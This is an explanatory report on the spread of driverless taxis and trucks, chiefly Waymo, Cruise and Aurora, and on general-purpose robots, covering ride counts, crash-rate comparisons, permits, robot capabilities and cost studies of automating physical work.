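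DARPA, the research agency of the US military, started the field with prize races. In March 2004 it offered $1 million for the vehicle that drove itself fastest over about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert. No vehicle finished, and the best covered less than eight miles. In October 2005 five vehicles completed a similar course, and Stanford University's was the fastest. A third race, in November 2007, added traffic and junctions on the streets of a disused air base. Six teams finished, and Carnegie Mellon University won.

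Google began a self-driving project in 2009, according to an NBC News report quoted by Human Progress, and later turned it into a separate company, Waymo. In March 2015 Chris Urmson, who then led the project, told a TED audience that his eldest son could get a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was "committed to making sure that doesn't happen". Four and a half years later, Waymo was giving driverless rides only to a small group of testers near Phoenix. In August 2016 Ford promised large numbers of driverless vehicles for ride-hailing by 2021, but in October 2022 it closed its self-driving venture, Argo AI, without having produced them. In September 2016 John Zimmer, a founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that driverless fleets would provide "the majority of Lyft rides" within five years, but in 2021 nearly every Lyft ride still had a driver.

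Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020, so the forecasters were roughly right about when a product would exist. But they badly overestimated how fast it would spread, because they assumed that a car that could drive itself in one suburb would soon drive everywhere.

### Rides per week

Waymo publishes its ride counts irregularly. The figures below for 2023 and 2025 come from eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, and those for 2024 come from Fortune (2024). The last two figures come from Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026) and the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026).

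| Date | Waymo's paid rides per week |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | 10,000 |
| May 2024 | 50,000 |
| August 2024 | 100,000 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 |
| February 2026 | over 400,000 |
| May 2026 | 500,000 |

Waymo's rides grew about fivefold a year until spring 2025, then only doubled in the next year. By early 2026, Waymo was providing less than half of the one million rides a week that eWeek had suggested it would reach if the earlier growth rate continued.

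A logistic curve can be fitted to Waymo's weekly ride counts, but the ceiling it gives is too unstable to be useful. On a logistic curve, the gap between the reciprocal of the ride count and the reciprocal of the ceiling shrinks by the same factor every year, so three yearly counts are enough to calculate the ceiling. The counts for spring 2023, 2024 and 2025 (10,000, 50,000 and 250,000) grow fivefold each year, so they imply no ceiling. The counts for 2024, 2025 and 2026 (50,000, 250,000 and 500,000) imply a ceiling of about 583,000 rides a week, which Waymo had almost reached. If the 2026 count were 10% higher, the ceiling would be about 680,000.

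The ride counts also reflect the size of Waymo's fleet more than demand for rides. In September 2024 Waymo had about 300 vehicles each in San Francisco and Phoenix, its two main markets, according to The Verge Today. A recall in May 2026 covered 3,791 vehicles. Rides rose about fivefold over that period and the fleet about sixfold, so each car gave roughly 20 rides a day at both dates. Growth in rides will slow when Waymo buys fewer cars or regulators close a market, and neither would be much evidence about demand.

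The newest detailed counts cover only California. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo gave 1.53 million rides in the state in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. That was 50% more than a year before but only 8% above the previous weekly peak, in April. Waymo has also started service in new cities outside California. It served six metropolitan areas in February 2026 and 15 cities by November.

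Waymo's share of the market is still small. Lyft, the smaller of the two big American ride-hailing companies, reported about 830 million rides in 2024, or 16 million a week. If Lyft has about a quarter of the market, Americans take about 64 million ride-hailing trips a week, and Waymo's 500,000 are under 1% of them, even without counting ordinary taxis. If driverless cars could eventually take all these trips, and their rides doubled yearly in this early phase before growth slowed as the market filled, they would reach half of the market in about seven years. At half that growth rate, they would take about fourteen.

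China's largest operator is Apollo Go, owned by the internet company Baidu. It had reached 30 cities worldwide by October 2026, according to 杨 (2026) in *百度Q3财报*, but it was only testing in some of them, such as London and Hong Kong. Its cars drove about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter and had driven more than 390 million in total by the end of October. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles (about 54 million kilometres) in California alone that quarter. Apollo Go is in more cities, but Waymo seems to drive more in each.

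### Opening a new city

Waymo first maps a city in detail. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes closed-course trials followed by phased testing on public roads. The cars first drive themselves with a specialist behind the wheel, then without one, carrying only employees. Waymo then opens rides to people on a waiting list, and finally to anyone with the app. Waymo says the last step took six months in Dallas and Houston, from February to August 2026. In July, it announced that its cars in Denver, San Diego and Tampa would soon drive without a specialist, and public rides began there on 1 September.

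These intervals are far shorter than the eleven years between the start of Google's project and the public service in Phoenix, so much of what the software learns in one city carries over to the next. But the first service area in a city can be small, such as the roughly 24 square miles covered in Las Vegas, according to Asianet Newsable's *Waymo Opens Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas*.

Each city also needs people who can remotely help cars that get stuck. Hubbard counts 161,824 remote assistance stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, about 4 for every 100 rides. The rate was 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters, so the work grew with the miles driven. If each took ten minutes, the stops would occupy about 54 full-time workers, a small number for four million rides. Waymo also has to pay people to stand by, and the bigger difficulty is when many cars stop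 at once, as happened in San Francisco during a power cut.

Waymo needs depots in every city it serves, where staff charge, clean and repair its electric cars. Like an automated warehouse, a depot costs about the same whether its cars are busy or not. A depot far from riders also adds empty miles. In California, 47.9% of the miles Waymo drove in the third quarter had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the second. Hubbard suggests that the fleet had outgrown demand over the summer, or that Waymo was preparing new areas. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

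The vehicle's cost per ride depends heavily on how many rides it gives each day. If a car and its sensors cost $100,000 and last five years, the vehicle costs about $2.70 a ride at 20 rides a day and $5.50 at 10. A human driver's pay is more than either amount on most trips, so the cost of the vehicle alone probably would not make a busy service unprofitable.

Waymo still seems to be far from profit. Alphabet's division for Waymo and other young businesses lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). The accounts do not separate Waymo's running costs from its spending on expansion. Investors gave the company $16 billion in February, and it borrowed another $5 billion in October, so a lack of money is not limiting it at present.

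### Permits and local opposition

In California, a driverless taxi company needs permission from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles decides where the cars may drive without a human driver, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether they may carry paying passengers. By July 2026, a delay at the CPUC was preventing Waymo from expanding in the state and from charging for rides in the Ojai, its new Chinese-made car, according to Ars Technica's *Free Waymo rides in California?* (2026). Rides in the Ojai were free until the agency decided.

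That decision came in a letter dated 14 August. Waymo had asked the CPUC to approve the Ojai and a passenger safety plan for areas that the DMV had already accepted (CPUC, 2026). Waymo's filings to the agency then covered 18 counties, up from five, though it did not yet offer rides in much of that area. In August 2026 its rivals Zoox, Nuro and WeRide held only pilot permits from the CPUC, which do not allow fares, according to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*.

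City governments have less say than state regulators. In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission allowed Waymo and its competitor Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, although the city's fire department complained that the cars got in the way of its crews. Drivers also have reason to object. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports that ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked and earned less since Waymo arrived, though other changes in the city over the same period may explain part of the fall.

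### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, less than two months after that approval, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because, it alleged, the company had not shown officials the video of the dragging at their first meeting. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide two days later and recalled all 950 of its cars. Its chief executive resigned in November. The company later paid $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), for incomplete crash reports, and a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false one. In December 2024 its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi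 business after spending more than $10 billion on it.

A human driver caused the first collision, and engineers could have fixed the software's mistake afterwards, but Cruise could not easily regain the trust of the agencies that had to let it back on the road. Losing its permits ended its service, though the fines were small for a company of its size.

The setback was short for the technology as a whole. According to Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California*, passengers traveled less than half a million miles a month in the state's driverless taxis until mid-2024. The monthly total then rose to nearly five million miles by September 2025, all of it with Waymo.

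### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo began carrying riders on California's freeways in November 2025, stopped in May 2026 after cars drove into construction zones, and resumed at the end of July. In November 2026 three of its cars entered a closed construction area on Highway 101, and another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. The DMV barred Waymo from all the state's freeways effective 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in other states.

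A company that owns its whole fleet and runs it on one program can send a fix to every vehicle at once, but every vehicle also has the same defect at the same time. After a car entered a flooded road on 20 April 2026, Waymo sent a temporary fix to every vehicle the same day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. A carmaker that sells to the public would have had to contact thousands of owners. Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June to correct how they handled construction zones, and the problem was still there five months later.

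The earlier pause reduced Waymo's rides in California to about 9% below June's level in July and August. They recovered in September as the freeways reopened to its cars. Most of its service runs on ordinary streets, so the new ban is much less serious than the one that ended Cruise.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo publishes a comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers. The latest update covers 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports it must file under federal rules, and counts them regardless of fault. The human rate comes from police records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties, on the same types of road. Waymo weights this rate towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and raises it for injury crashes because drivers do not report an estimated 32%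 of them to the police.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Over the whole distance, Waymo's cars were in about 182 crashes with injuries, compared with about 1,023 expected for human drivers. The largest reductions were at junctions, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. Rear-end crashes were only 48% below the expected number, probably because careful driving can do little to prevent a car from being hit from behind.

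Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's reduction would still be 74%. The figure for serious crashes is based on only three Waymo cases, compared with 58 expected. The 95% confidence interval for a count of three is about 0.6 to 8.8, and even 8.8 cases would be a reduction of 85%.

Critics quoted by The Verge Today argue that Waymo's cars do well on safety partly because they often have nobody inside to hurt. But empty cars can still hit pedestrians, and Waymo had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected at the human rate. The average human crash rate is also easy to beat because it includes drunk drivers and old cars. It is the right comparison if robotaxis replace ordinary traffic, but they mostly replace ride-hailing drivers, and no public data give those drivers' crash rates in enough detail to compare.

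The human benchmark leaves out freeways, so the comparison is not evidence that Waymo is safe on the roads where California has now stopped it. It doesn't cover driving in snow either, because the five areas get very little. It can't show whether the cars prevent deaths, because at the national rate of about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to cause only three or four deaths over this distance.

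Although Waymo analyses its own record, there is strong evidence that its cars injure far fewer people on city streets than human drivers do, because it publishes the data and a peer-reviewed journal published an earlier version of the analysis. Baidu's claims are harder to assess. Its chief executive, Robin Li, said in November 2026 that driverless taxis were about ten times as safe as human drivers, according to 凤凰网's *李彦宏APEC谈自动驾驶* (2026), but he did not explain how the figure was calculated.

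Safety therefore no longer seems to be the main reason for slow growth on the streets where Waymo already operates. Regulators still judge the cars by single incidents as well as by average safety. This is reasonable to a degree, because a car with a good record elsewhere could still kill several workers by driving into a construction zone at freeway speed.

### Driverless trucks in Texas

Trucks, unlike taxis, need only a few long routes with hardly any pedestrians, but they are heavy, take a long time to stop and run mostly on freeways. Aurora, which Urmson co-founded after leaving Google, began hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. A few weeks later, the truck's manufacturer asked it to put an observer back in the driver's seat.

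By September 2026 Aurora had 20 driverless trucks running on the Houston route and between Fort Worth and El Paso, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Autonomous trucking company Aurora looks to accelerate toward profitability*, a republished CNBC report. The United States has about 3.5 million heavy trucks. By October Aurora had driven more than 500,000 driverless miles since its launch, according to Financial Express' *Driverless 18-wheelers are hitting US roads*. That is one five-hundredth of Waymo's distance, and too little to compare Aurora's crash rate with that of human truck drivers.

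Aurora expected to have 200 trucks by the end of 2026 and 1,000 by the end of 2027, and it aims for 30,000 in 2030 (FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes*). To meet that target, its fleet would have to grow 3.5-fold every year for four years. Waymo's rides grew faster than that at first, but slowed to doubling each year once it had a few thousand cars. Even 30,000 trucks would be under 1% of the American fleet. Some customers have placed firm orders, including 500 trucks for Charger Logistics in 2027 and 2028. Urmson's forecast about driving licences is a reason to treat the 2030 figure as a hope.

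The main reason to buy driverless trucks is cost. Bank of America estimates that Aurora's service will cost about $0.85 a mile, compared with $1.30 for a driver's wages and benefits. A driverless truck could also run for 20 hours a day, while federal rules limit a driver to 11. The extra hours help little on the trip between Dallas and Houston, which takes about four hours, but they help more on routes too long for one driver to finish in a day. Sean Wu, who runs the shipping marketplace uShip, points out that drivers also deal with customers and protect the load. Without a driver, a company has to pay somebody else to do that work at each end.

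Several federal rules assume that a driver is present. One of the larger obstacles to driverless trucking was the rule that when a truck stops on a highway shoulder, the driver must get out and place warning triangles around it. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) refused in December 2024 to let driverless trucks use flashing beacons on the cab instead. It agreed in autumn 2026, despite opposition from independent truckers and road safety groups, as Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production* reports.

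Drivers also have to inspect their trucks and stop for roadside checks. The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, which sets North American inspection standards, has written a separate procedure for driverless trucks. Trained staff inspect the truck more thoroughly before it leaves, and the truck then signals to officers along the route that it has passed. This moves work from the road to the depot and adds to the cost of integrating each new terminal.

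State law determines whether a truck may travel without a driver, so a route that crosses a state line needs permission from both states. Texas has allowed driverless vehicles since 2017, and in 2025 it passed a law requiring their commercial operators to get state authorisation. The state is large enough for a company to build a long, busy route entirely within it. Kodiak planned to start driverless runs for IKEA between Dallas and Houston by the end of 2026, and Volvo and Waabi are testing on the same road.

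## General-purpose robots in factories, building and care work

A general-purpose robot is intended to do many different tasks without being rebuilt or reprogrammed for each one. The same machine might load a welding station in the morning and stack boxes in the afternoon. Many current designs are humanoid, with two arms and roughly human proportions, because they have to work in places designed for people. Such robots are still rare in paid work. Millions of narrower robots are already in use, but most firms never bought one, and their reasons apply to general-purpose robots too.

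### The robots already at work

The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted 4.66 million industrial robots in the world's factories in 2024, 9% more than a year before. At that rate the stock would double about every eight years. Most of these robots stay in one place and repeat the same task, according to The Economist's *Robots will have a staggering economic impact*.

Robot density is the number of robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. In 2023 it was 1,012 in South Korea, 470 in China, 429 in Germany, 419 in Japan and 295 in the United States, with a world average of 162, according to the International Federation of Robotics. South Korea's density was high partly because it specialises in cars and electronics, the industries that buy the most robots.

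About 2% of American firms used robots between 2016 and 2018, according to a US Census Bureau survey. These firms were mostly large, so the share of workers whose employer had robots was much higher.

In *The Puzzle of the Missing Robots* (2022), Suzanne Berger and Benjamin Armstrong of MIT asked why smaller manufacturers hold back from using robots. They visited factories in several American states and found few robots in the smaller ones, and the price of the machine was only part of the reason. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson cite their work in *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) to support the point that installing a robot and fitting it into production are bigger barriers than the hardware. They add that firms need skilled people to program and maintain the robot.

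Small manufacturers also tend to make short runs of many different parts, which raises the integration cost per part. Suppose setting up a robot for a new part costs $4,000 in engineers' time and new grippers, and the robot then saves 50 cents per part. The firm breaks even after 8,000 parts. A car plant can reach that number within days, but a workshop that makes 500 of each part never does, even if the robot is free. A robot that could learn a new part in an afternoon would help such a workshop far more than a cheaper arm.

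### What robots could do at the start of 2026

In *Where Autonomy Works*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) assessed robots on 14 tasks in February 2026. They looked at reliability, speed, cost and transfer, which is a robot's ability to handle objects and places not in its training. They left out machines that follow a fixed script, and therefore most of the 4.66 million robots.

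| Rating | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Early research | Assembling flat-pack furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Validated in the laboratory | Sorting packages on a conveyor; folding laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot | Moving a person through a large building; delivering food |
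| Routine commercial use | Picking items of varying weight and fragility; inspecting pipes and cables under water |

Three of the four tasks that robots do in real use mainly involve moving from one place to another. Rivière and Denain explain that a robot can be 10 cm off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. The fourth task is picking, which Amazon's Vulcan does in a warehouse that Amazon designed for its robots. Boston Dynamics' Stretch also unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people can. It costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000, and an employee still has to take it to each container.

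Rivière and Denain regard transferring skills to new situations as the main obstacle. Physical Intelligence, a Californian developer of robot software, has filmed a robot unlocking a familiar door with a key, but not an unfamiliar one. DYNA Robotics has gone further in paid work. Its robots folded more than 200,000 towels for ten laundry customers in three months, 99% of them to an acceptable standard. Towels are nearly identical, so folding them works commercially, while folding mixed household laundry does not.

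The review also reports a promising result for short production runs. Physical Intelligence needed less than nine hours of recorded demonstrations for most of a set of difficult tasks. If a worker paid $40 an hour gave nine hours of demonstrations for a new part, teaching the robot would cost $360, and the workshop in the earlier example would break even after 720 parts instead of 8,000. But the robots succeeded at these tasks only about 52% of the time, and a robot that fails that often would not save the workshop money.

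Robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. Rivière and Denain do not consider this the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. But to match a person's eight-hour day in 20 hours, a robot can be at most 2.5 times slower. A robot 3 times slower does 6.7 hours' worth of work in that time, and one 10 times slower does two. Slowness matters much less in a home, where the owner can leave the robot folding shirts all afternoon.

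Reliability matters more in factories and warehouses. Figure, another Californian company, showed an hour of uncut film of a humanoid robot sorting packages, with a claimed accuracy of 95%. At 2,000 packages a day, a robot with that accuracy would make 100 mistakes for somebody to correct. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse picking robots are more than 99% accurate and may reach 99.9%, which would mean two mistakes a day at the same volume.

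### Language models at the controls

Since at least 2022, researchers have been connecting robots to general language models that weren't built for robotics, but the results improved sharply in 2026. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of these models, OpenAI's Astra, has beaten the best specialised robot models at handling objects.

In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong describes a test that the firm Artificial Analysis published on 25 November 2026. Nine models wrote code to control a simulated G1, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree. They had five practice runs at each of ten household and industrial tasks, then were tested in rooms they had not seen. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71 points out of 100 and completed 61 of its 100 attempts. The earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 46 points.

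The models were much better at moving the robot around than at handling objects. All nine got full marks for moving through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. None put any laundry into the washing machine, and together they placed five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. When they put a box on a shelf, they always pressed it between the robot's palms rather than closing its fingers around it. Rivière and Denain found the same gap between navigation and handling in February. However, a simulation may make gripping harder or easier than it is in reality.

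Better control software can remove some of the remaining slowness without a change of model. Laurente-Ticong also reports an experiment by Robocurve in which Astra used real robotic arms to stand three bottles upright. With better control software and the same model, successes rose from 5 out of 10 to 10 out of 10, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. The average cost of running the model fell from $164.34 an attempt to $12.72. That is still about half an hour's pay for a worker on $25 an hour, and a person can do the job in a few seconds.

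Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated how quickly robots would progress. In 1983 a Wall Street analyst thought the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and in 2005 a South Korean minister expected every household in the country to have a robot by 2020. Bhamidipaty and colleagues collected many such predictions, and most of those whose dates have passed expected robots too soon. But the designer of a hard test for humanoid robots told Scientific American (*He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*) that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with only cameras and simple grippers. He had expected tasks such as turning a key to require a sense of touch, but Physical Intelligence's robots did them without one.

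The Economist estimates that the abilities of language models connected to robots are doubling every two months, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Roboty*. That would be a 64-fold gain in a year, but its meaning depends on what is doubling, since a robot that succeeds at 52% of attempts can't double its success rate. In April 2026, *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reported Stanford University's finding that robots still failed at about 88% of household tasks. Robot software is clearly improving quickly, and anything written about its limits in early 2026 is already somewhat out of date, but gripping is still the weak point in the newest results.

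### Humanoids in factories

The best-known pilot took place at BMW's car plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure reported in November 2025 that its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts over eleven months, for more than 30,000 cars. The robots took each part from a rack and placed it in a fixture, where ordinary robot arms welded it. Figure counted about 1,250 hours of running time, or about 72 parts an hour. A full-time worker would work around 1,900 hours over the same period. The pilot is good evidence that a humanoid can keep doing a real factory job for months, but not that it can do many different jobs, since the robots did one task in one place. Figure has not published what the work cost.

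CATL, a Chinese battery maker, uses humanoid robots to plug connectors into battery packs, and claims 99% reliability at human speed. Rivière and Denain find this notable because the connectors hang from flexible cables that twist and sag, which robots usually handle badly. If CATL's claim is true, this result is more impressive than Figure's.

Most humanoid robots do not work in factories, building or care. According to an estimate in Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*, over 60% of the robots that makers shipped between January and June 2026 went to research, entertainment or the collection of data. Robots learn gymnastic movements in simulations, where they can repeat each one thousands of times in seconds. They then perform them almost blindly, so an unexpected kerb or a small child can make them fall.

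The average price of a Unitree humanoid robot fell 72%, from 593,400 yuan (about $82,600) in 2023 to 166,400 yuan in 2025. Part of that drop may come from selling more small models such as the G1, which sells for about $13,500. Figure's humanoid costs about $130,000. If it worked 20 hours a day at a quarter of human speed, 300 days a year for five years, the hardware would cost about $17 for each hour of human work it replaced. The purchase price alone would not rule out the robot in a high-wage country, but its owner would also have to pay for installation, repairs and people to step in when it fails, and the robot would have to last the full five years. Reflex, a robot maker in Brooklyn, wants the wires in its robots to survive at least 20 million bends.

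Some companies already sell the labour of humanoid robots by the hour. Tau Robotics charges customers in San Francisco $60 an hour for a robot to clean their homes. Its rivals offer human cleaners for far less because they want recordings of the cleaners at work, so their prices don't show what the service costs to provide.

### Three quarters of physical work, but only 0.3% of all work

*What work can robots do?* (2026), a study by Legate-Yang and Massenkoff for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares what robots can do with what they cost. It covers about 900 American occupations and 19,000 tasks, and weights each task by the time it takes and the number of people who do it. Physical tasks make up 46% of working time. Anthropic rated each one by the kind of place where a present-day robot could do it, and El Español's *El muro de los costes* (2026) gives the results.

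| Rating | Where a robot can do the task | Share of physical work |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | Nowhere yet | 26.3% |
| E1 | Only in a place built around the robot, such as an assembly line | 49.8% |
| E2 or E3 | In an orderly workplace such as a warehouse (E2), or even in an unpredictable one such as a street (E3) | 23.9% |

Robots can therefore do about 74% of physical work, or 34% of all work. But for two thirds of that 34%, employers would first have to rebuild the workplace to suit the machine, as factory owners did for electric motors. Without rebuilding, robots could do about 11% of all work.

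Anthropic averages the ratings of each occupation's tasks on a scale from 0 to 3. Among occupations with at least 20,000 workers, taxi drivers have the highest average, at 2.2, and most of the others in the top ten also drive or operate vehicles. Restocking a shop's shelves rates lower than similar work in a warehouse because customers and clutter make a shop less predictable, according to Dagens PS's *Robotar kan ta över fler arbetsuppgifter*. Workers in exposed jobs earn an average of $22.88 an hour, compared with $52.97 in unexposed jobs.

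Robots are cost-competitive for 0.3% of work, less than a hundredth of the work they can do. Hand packing is one of the few cases. A robot costs $45,400 a year to do a hand packer's work, compared with $49,000 for a person, so an 8% rise in the robot's cost would erase the advantage. For welders, cleaners and dishwashers, automation costs between 3.8 and almost 6 times as much as employing people.

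If robot prices keep falling by about 3% a year, as equipment prices have in the past, it will take 40 years for robots just to become worth buying for 10% of all work. Tractor ownership took slightly less time to rise from 10% to 90% of its ceiling.

### How the forecast depends on prices

The 40-year forecast contains an estimate of how cheap robots have to become. After 40 years of 3% declines, the price is

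0.97⁴⁰ ≈ 0.30

of its present level, a fall of 70%. If prices fall by a fraction d each year, the time needed for the same fall is

t = ln(0.30) / ln(1 − d)

The same formula, with 0.20 in place of 0.30, gives the time until a robot that now costs five times as much as a person breaks even. Welding robots are close to this cost ratio.

| Yearly fall in robot costs | Years until robots are cheaper for 10% of work | Years until a robot that costs 5 times as much as a person breaks even |
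|---|---|---|
| 3% | 40 | 53 |
| 10% | 12 | 15 |
| 20% | 5.5 | 7 |
| 47% | 2 | 2.5 |

The last row is the rate at which the average price of Unitree's humanoids fell between 2023 and 2025. The result ranges from two to forty years depending on the rate of price decline, and nobody knows which rate will apply to robots that can do useful work.

The gains would also come late. If robots were 20% cheaper, the cost-competitive share would still be only 0.8%, according to *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026). Prices falling 3% a year would take about seven years to drop that far. Nearly all of the rise to 10% would come after that, so several years of negligible adoption would not rule out a large change later.

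The price of a robot is only part of the cost of using one. Suppose hardware makes up a third of an employer's total cost, and installation, programming and supervision make up the rest. If hardware gets 70% cheaper and nothing else changes, the total falls by only 23%, which would leave the cost-competitive share not far above 0.8%. Even free hardware would cut the total by only a third, so a 70% reduction also requires robots that are much cheaper to install and supervise, which depends on software. The fast progress of 2026 matters most for these costs, because a robot that takes spoken instructions needs fewer engineers to set it up.

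### Weak points in the estimate

Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to help judge what robots can do, based on existing demonstrations. Rivière and Denain warn that most demonstrations show a robot trained for one task in one setting. The 74% may therefore be too high, especially for tasks in purpose-built places, where one successful video could earn an E1 rating. This error would hardly change the 0.3%, which depends on the cost of the few tasks that robots already do well.

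The cost comparison probably errs in the other direction. Welding robots have worked in car plants for decades, but the study prices a replacement for most of what a welder does, including moving large parts, climbing ladders and checking quality. Most employers would instead buy a robot arm for the welds and keep people for the rest, as BMW did before it tried humanoids. The study also rates only work that people still do. Tasks that robots could do much more cheaply have often been automated already, so the low figure partly reflects past automation.

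Adoption also depends on wages, because employers compare a robot's cost with the pay of the person it would replace. If real wages rise by 1% a year while robot costs fall by 3%, robots' cost relative to wages falls by about 4% a year, and the 40 years shorten to 30. But if robots reduce demand for packers and drivers, their wages might stagnate or fall, which would slow adoption. Anthropic finds that over the past 50 years, jobs more exposed to robots had larger declines in wages and employment than others.

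Each year, robots have become able to do about 2% of the physical work that they previously could not. They still cannot do 26.3% of physical work, so at this rate the share they can do would rise by only half a percentage point in the first year, but could go from 74% to 88% after 40 years. This rate is an average over decades in which most robots followed scripts, and the pace in 2026 was probably faster.

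Together, these objections make 40 years look more like a slow case than a central forecast. A price fall of 10% a year seems plausible if humanoids become a mass product like drones, whose manufacturers have already made small electric motors better and cheaper. But the calculation covers only when robots become worth buying. Regulation, workers' and customers' preferences, and the time firms need to rebuild workplaces would add further delay.

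### Exposure without cost

In October 2026 Sartor and colleagues at MIT and New York University published an index based on 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping, moving over rough ground and sensing force, which they drew from 78 academic, industry and standards documents. A language model rated how closely each capability relates to each of 52 human abilities in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, and the researchers averaged 20 ratings for each of the 832 pairs. The index does not account for cost or the abilities of present-day robots.

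Let R be the total relatedness of a human ability to all 16 capabilities. An occupation's exposure is then the weighted average

exposure = Σ(R × w) / Σw

The weight w measures both how important an ability is in the job and how much of it the job needs. In an invented example with two abilities, manual dexterity has an R of 8 and speaking has an R of 3. A job with a weight of 0.4 on dexterity and 0.1 on speaking scores 7, and a job with the weights reversed scores 4.

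Sartor and colleagues rank pile-driver operators as the most exposed of 774 occupations and university teachers of foreign languages as the least. Like Anthropic, they find exposure concentrated in lower-paid jobs that need less education, and three of Anthropic's ten most exposed occupations are also in their top twenty. The two lists differ most on jobs that need fine control. Hand sewers rank near the top of Sartor and colleagues' list because their job consists largely of dexterity, which the index counts as a robot capability, although robots still struggle to fold a bedsheet. Airline pilots are also in the top twenty, for similar reasons. Sartor and colleagues call their index an upper bound, and it is mainly useful for identifying jobs that could change if general-purpose robots eventually work as their makers hope.

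An earlier study, *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg et al., 2024), found that computer vision, software that interprets images, could do many tasks that were not worth automating. It estimated that only 23% of the wages American firms paid for vision tasks went to tasks that were worth automating at the costs of the time. Its example was a small bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 and spending 6% of their time checking ingredients. Software that did all the checking would save $14,400 a year, too little to cover the cost of building and maintaining it.

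The equivalent share for robots in Anthropic's study is about 1%. The difference is plausible, since vision software needs only a camera and a computer, while a robot also needs arms, safety equipment and often a new layout. Vision software may also have become considerably cheaper since 2024. Svanberg and co-authors pointed out that a supplier could sell one system to many bakeries. A robot maker might similarly serve many small workshops by renting out machines by the hour.

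### Building sites

Construction companies have a strong motive to automate. The United States is short of hundreds of thousands of skilled building workers, and the industry's productivity has barely grown for decades. Operators of pile drivers, cranes and paving machines also rank high in the MIT index. Yet Rivière and Denain find that most robots now on building sites are built for a single step, such as demolition, bricklaying or surveying.

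A factory owner can arrange the floor around a robot and leave it that way for years. A building site changes every day and closes when the job ends, so the cost of integrating a robot recurs with each project. Mines use similar machines, but their trucks can haul rock along the same private roads day and night, and Caterpillar and Komatsu have deployed thousands of driverless ones. If paving or earth-moving robots spread soon, they will probably do so on large, repetitive projects such as motorways and solar farms.

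### Care homes in Japan

Nursing is among the jobs least exposed to robots in Anthropic's study, because today's robots can do little of it even in highly controlled places. Japan has still tried for years to bring robots into care with public subsidies, because its population is old and its nursing homes can't find enough staff. Most of these machines do one thing, such as help lift a resident out of bed, support walking, or use sensors in or near the bed to warn staff when a resident gets up at night. In a 2019 survey of more than 9,000 Japanese care providers, only about 10% had introduced any care robot.

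For *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), the anthropologist James Wright watched a Japanese nursing home try three robots. Two of them created extra work for staff. Staff stopped using a lifting machine within days because wheeling it from room to room took longer than lifting residents by hand. Pepper, a small humanoid, led exercise sessions, but a member of staff had to stand next to it and repeat its instructions. One nursing home is a small sample, but the lifting machine would cause the same problem wherever staff had to move it between rooms.

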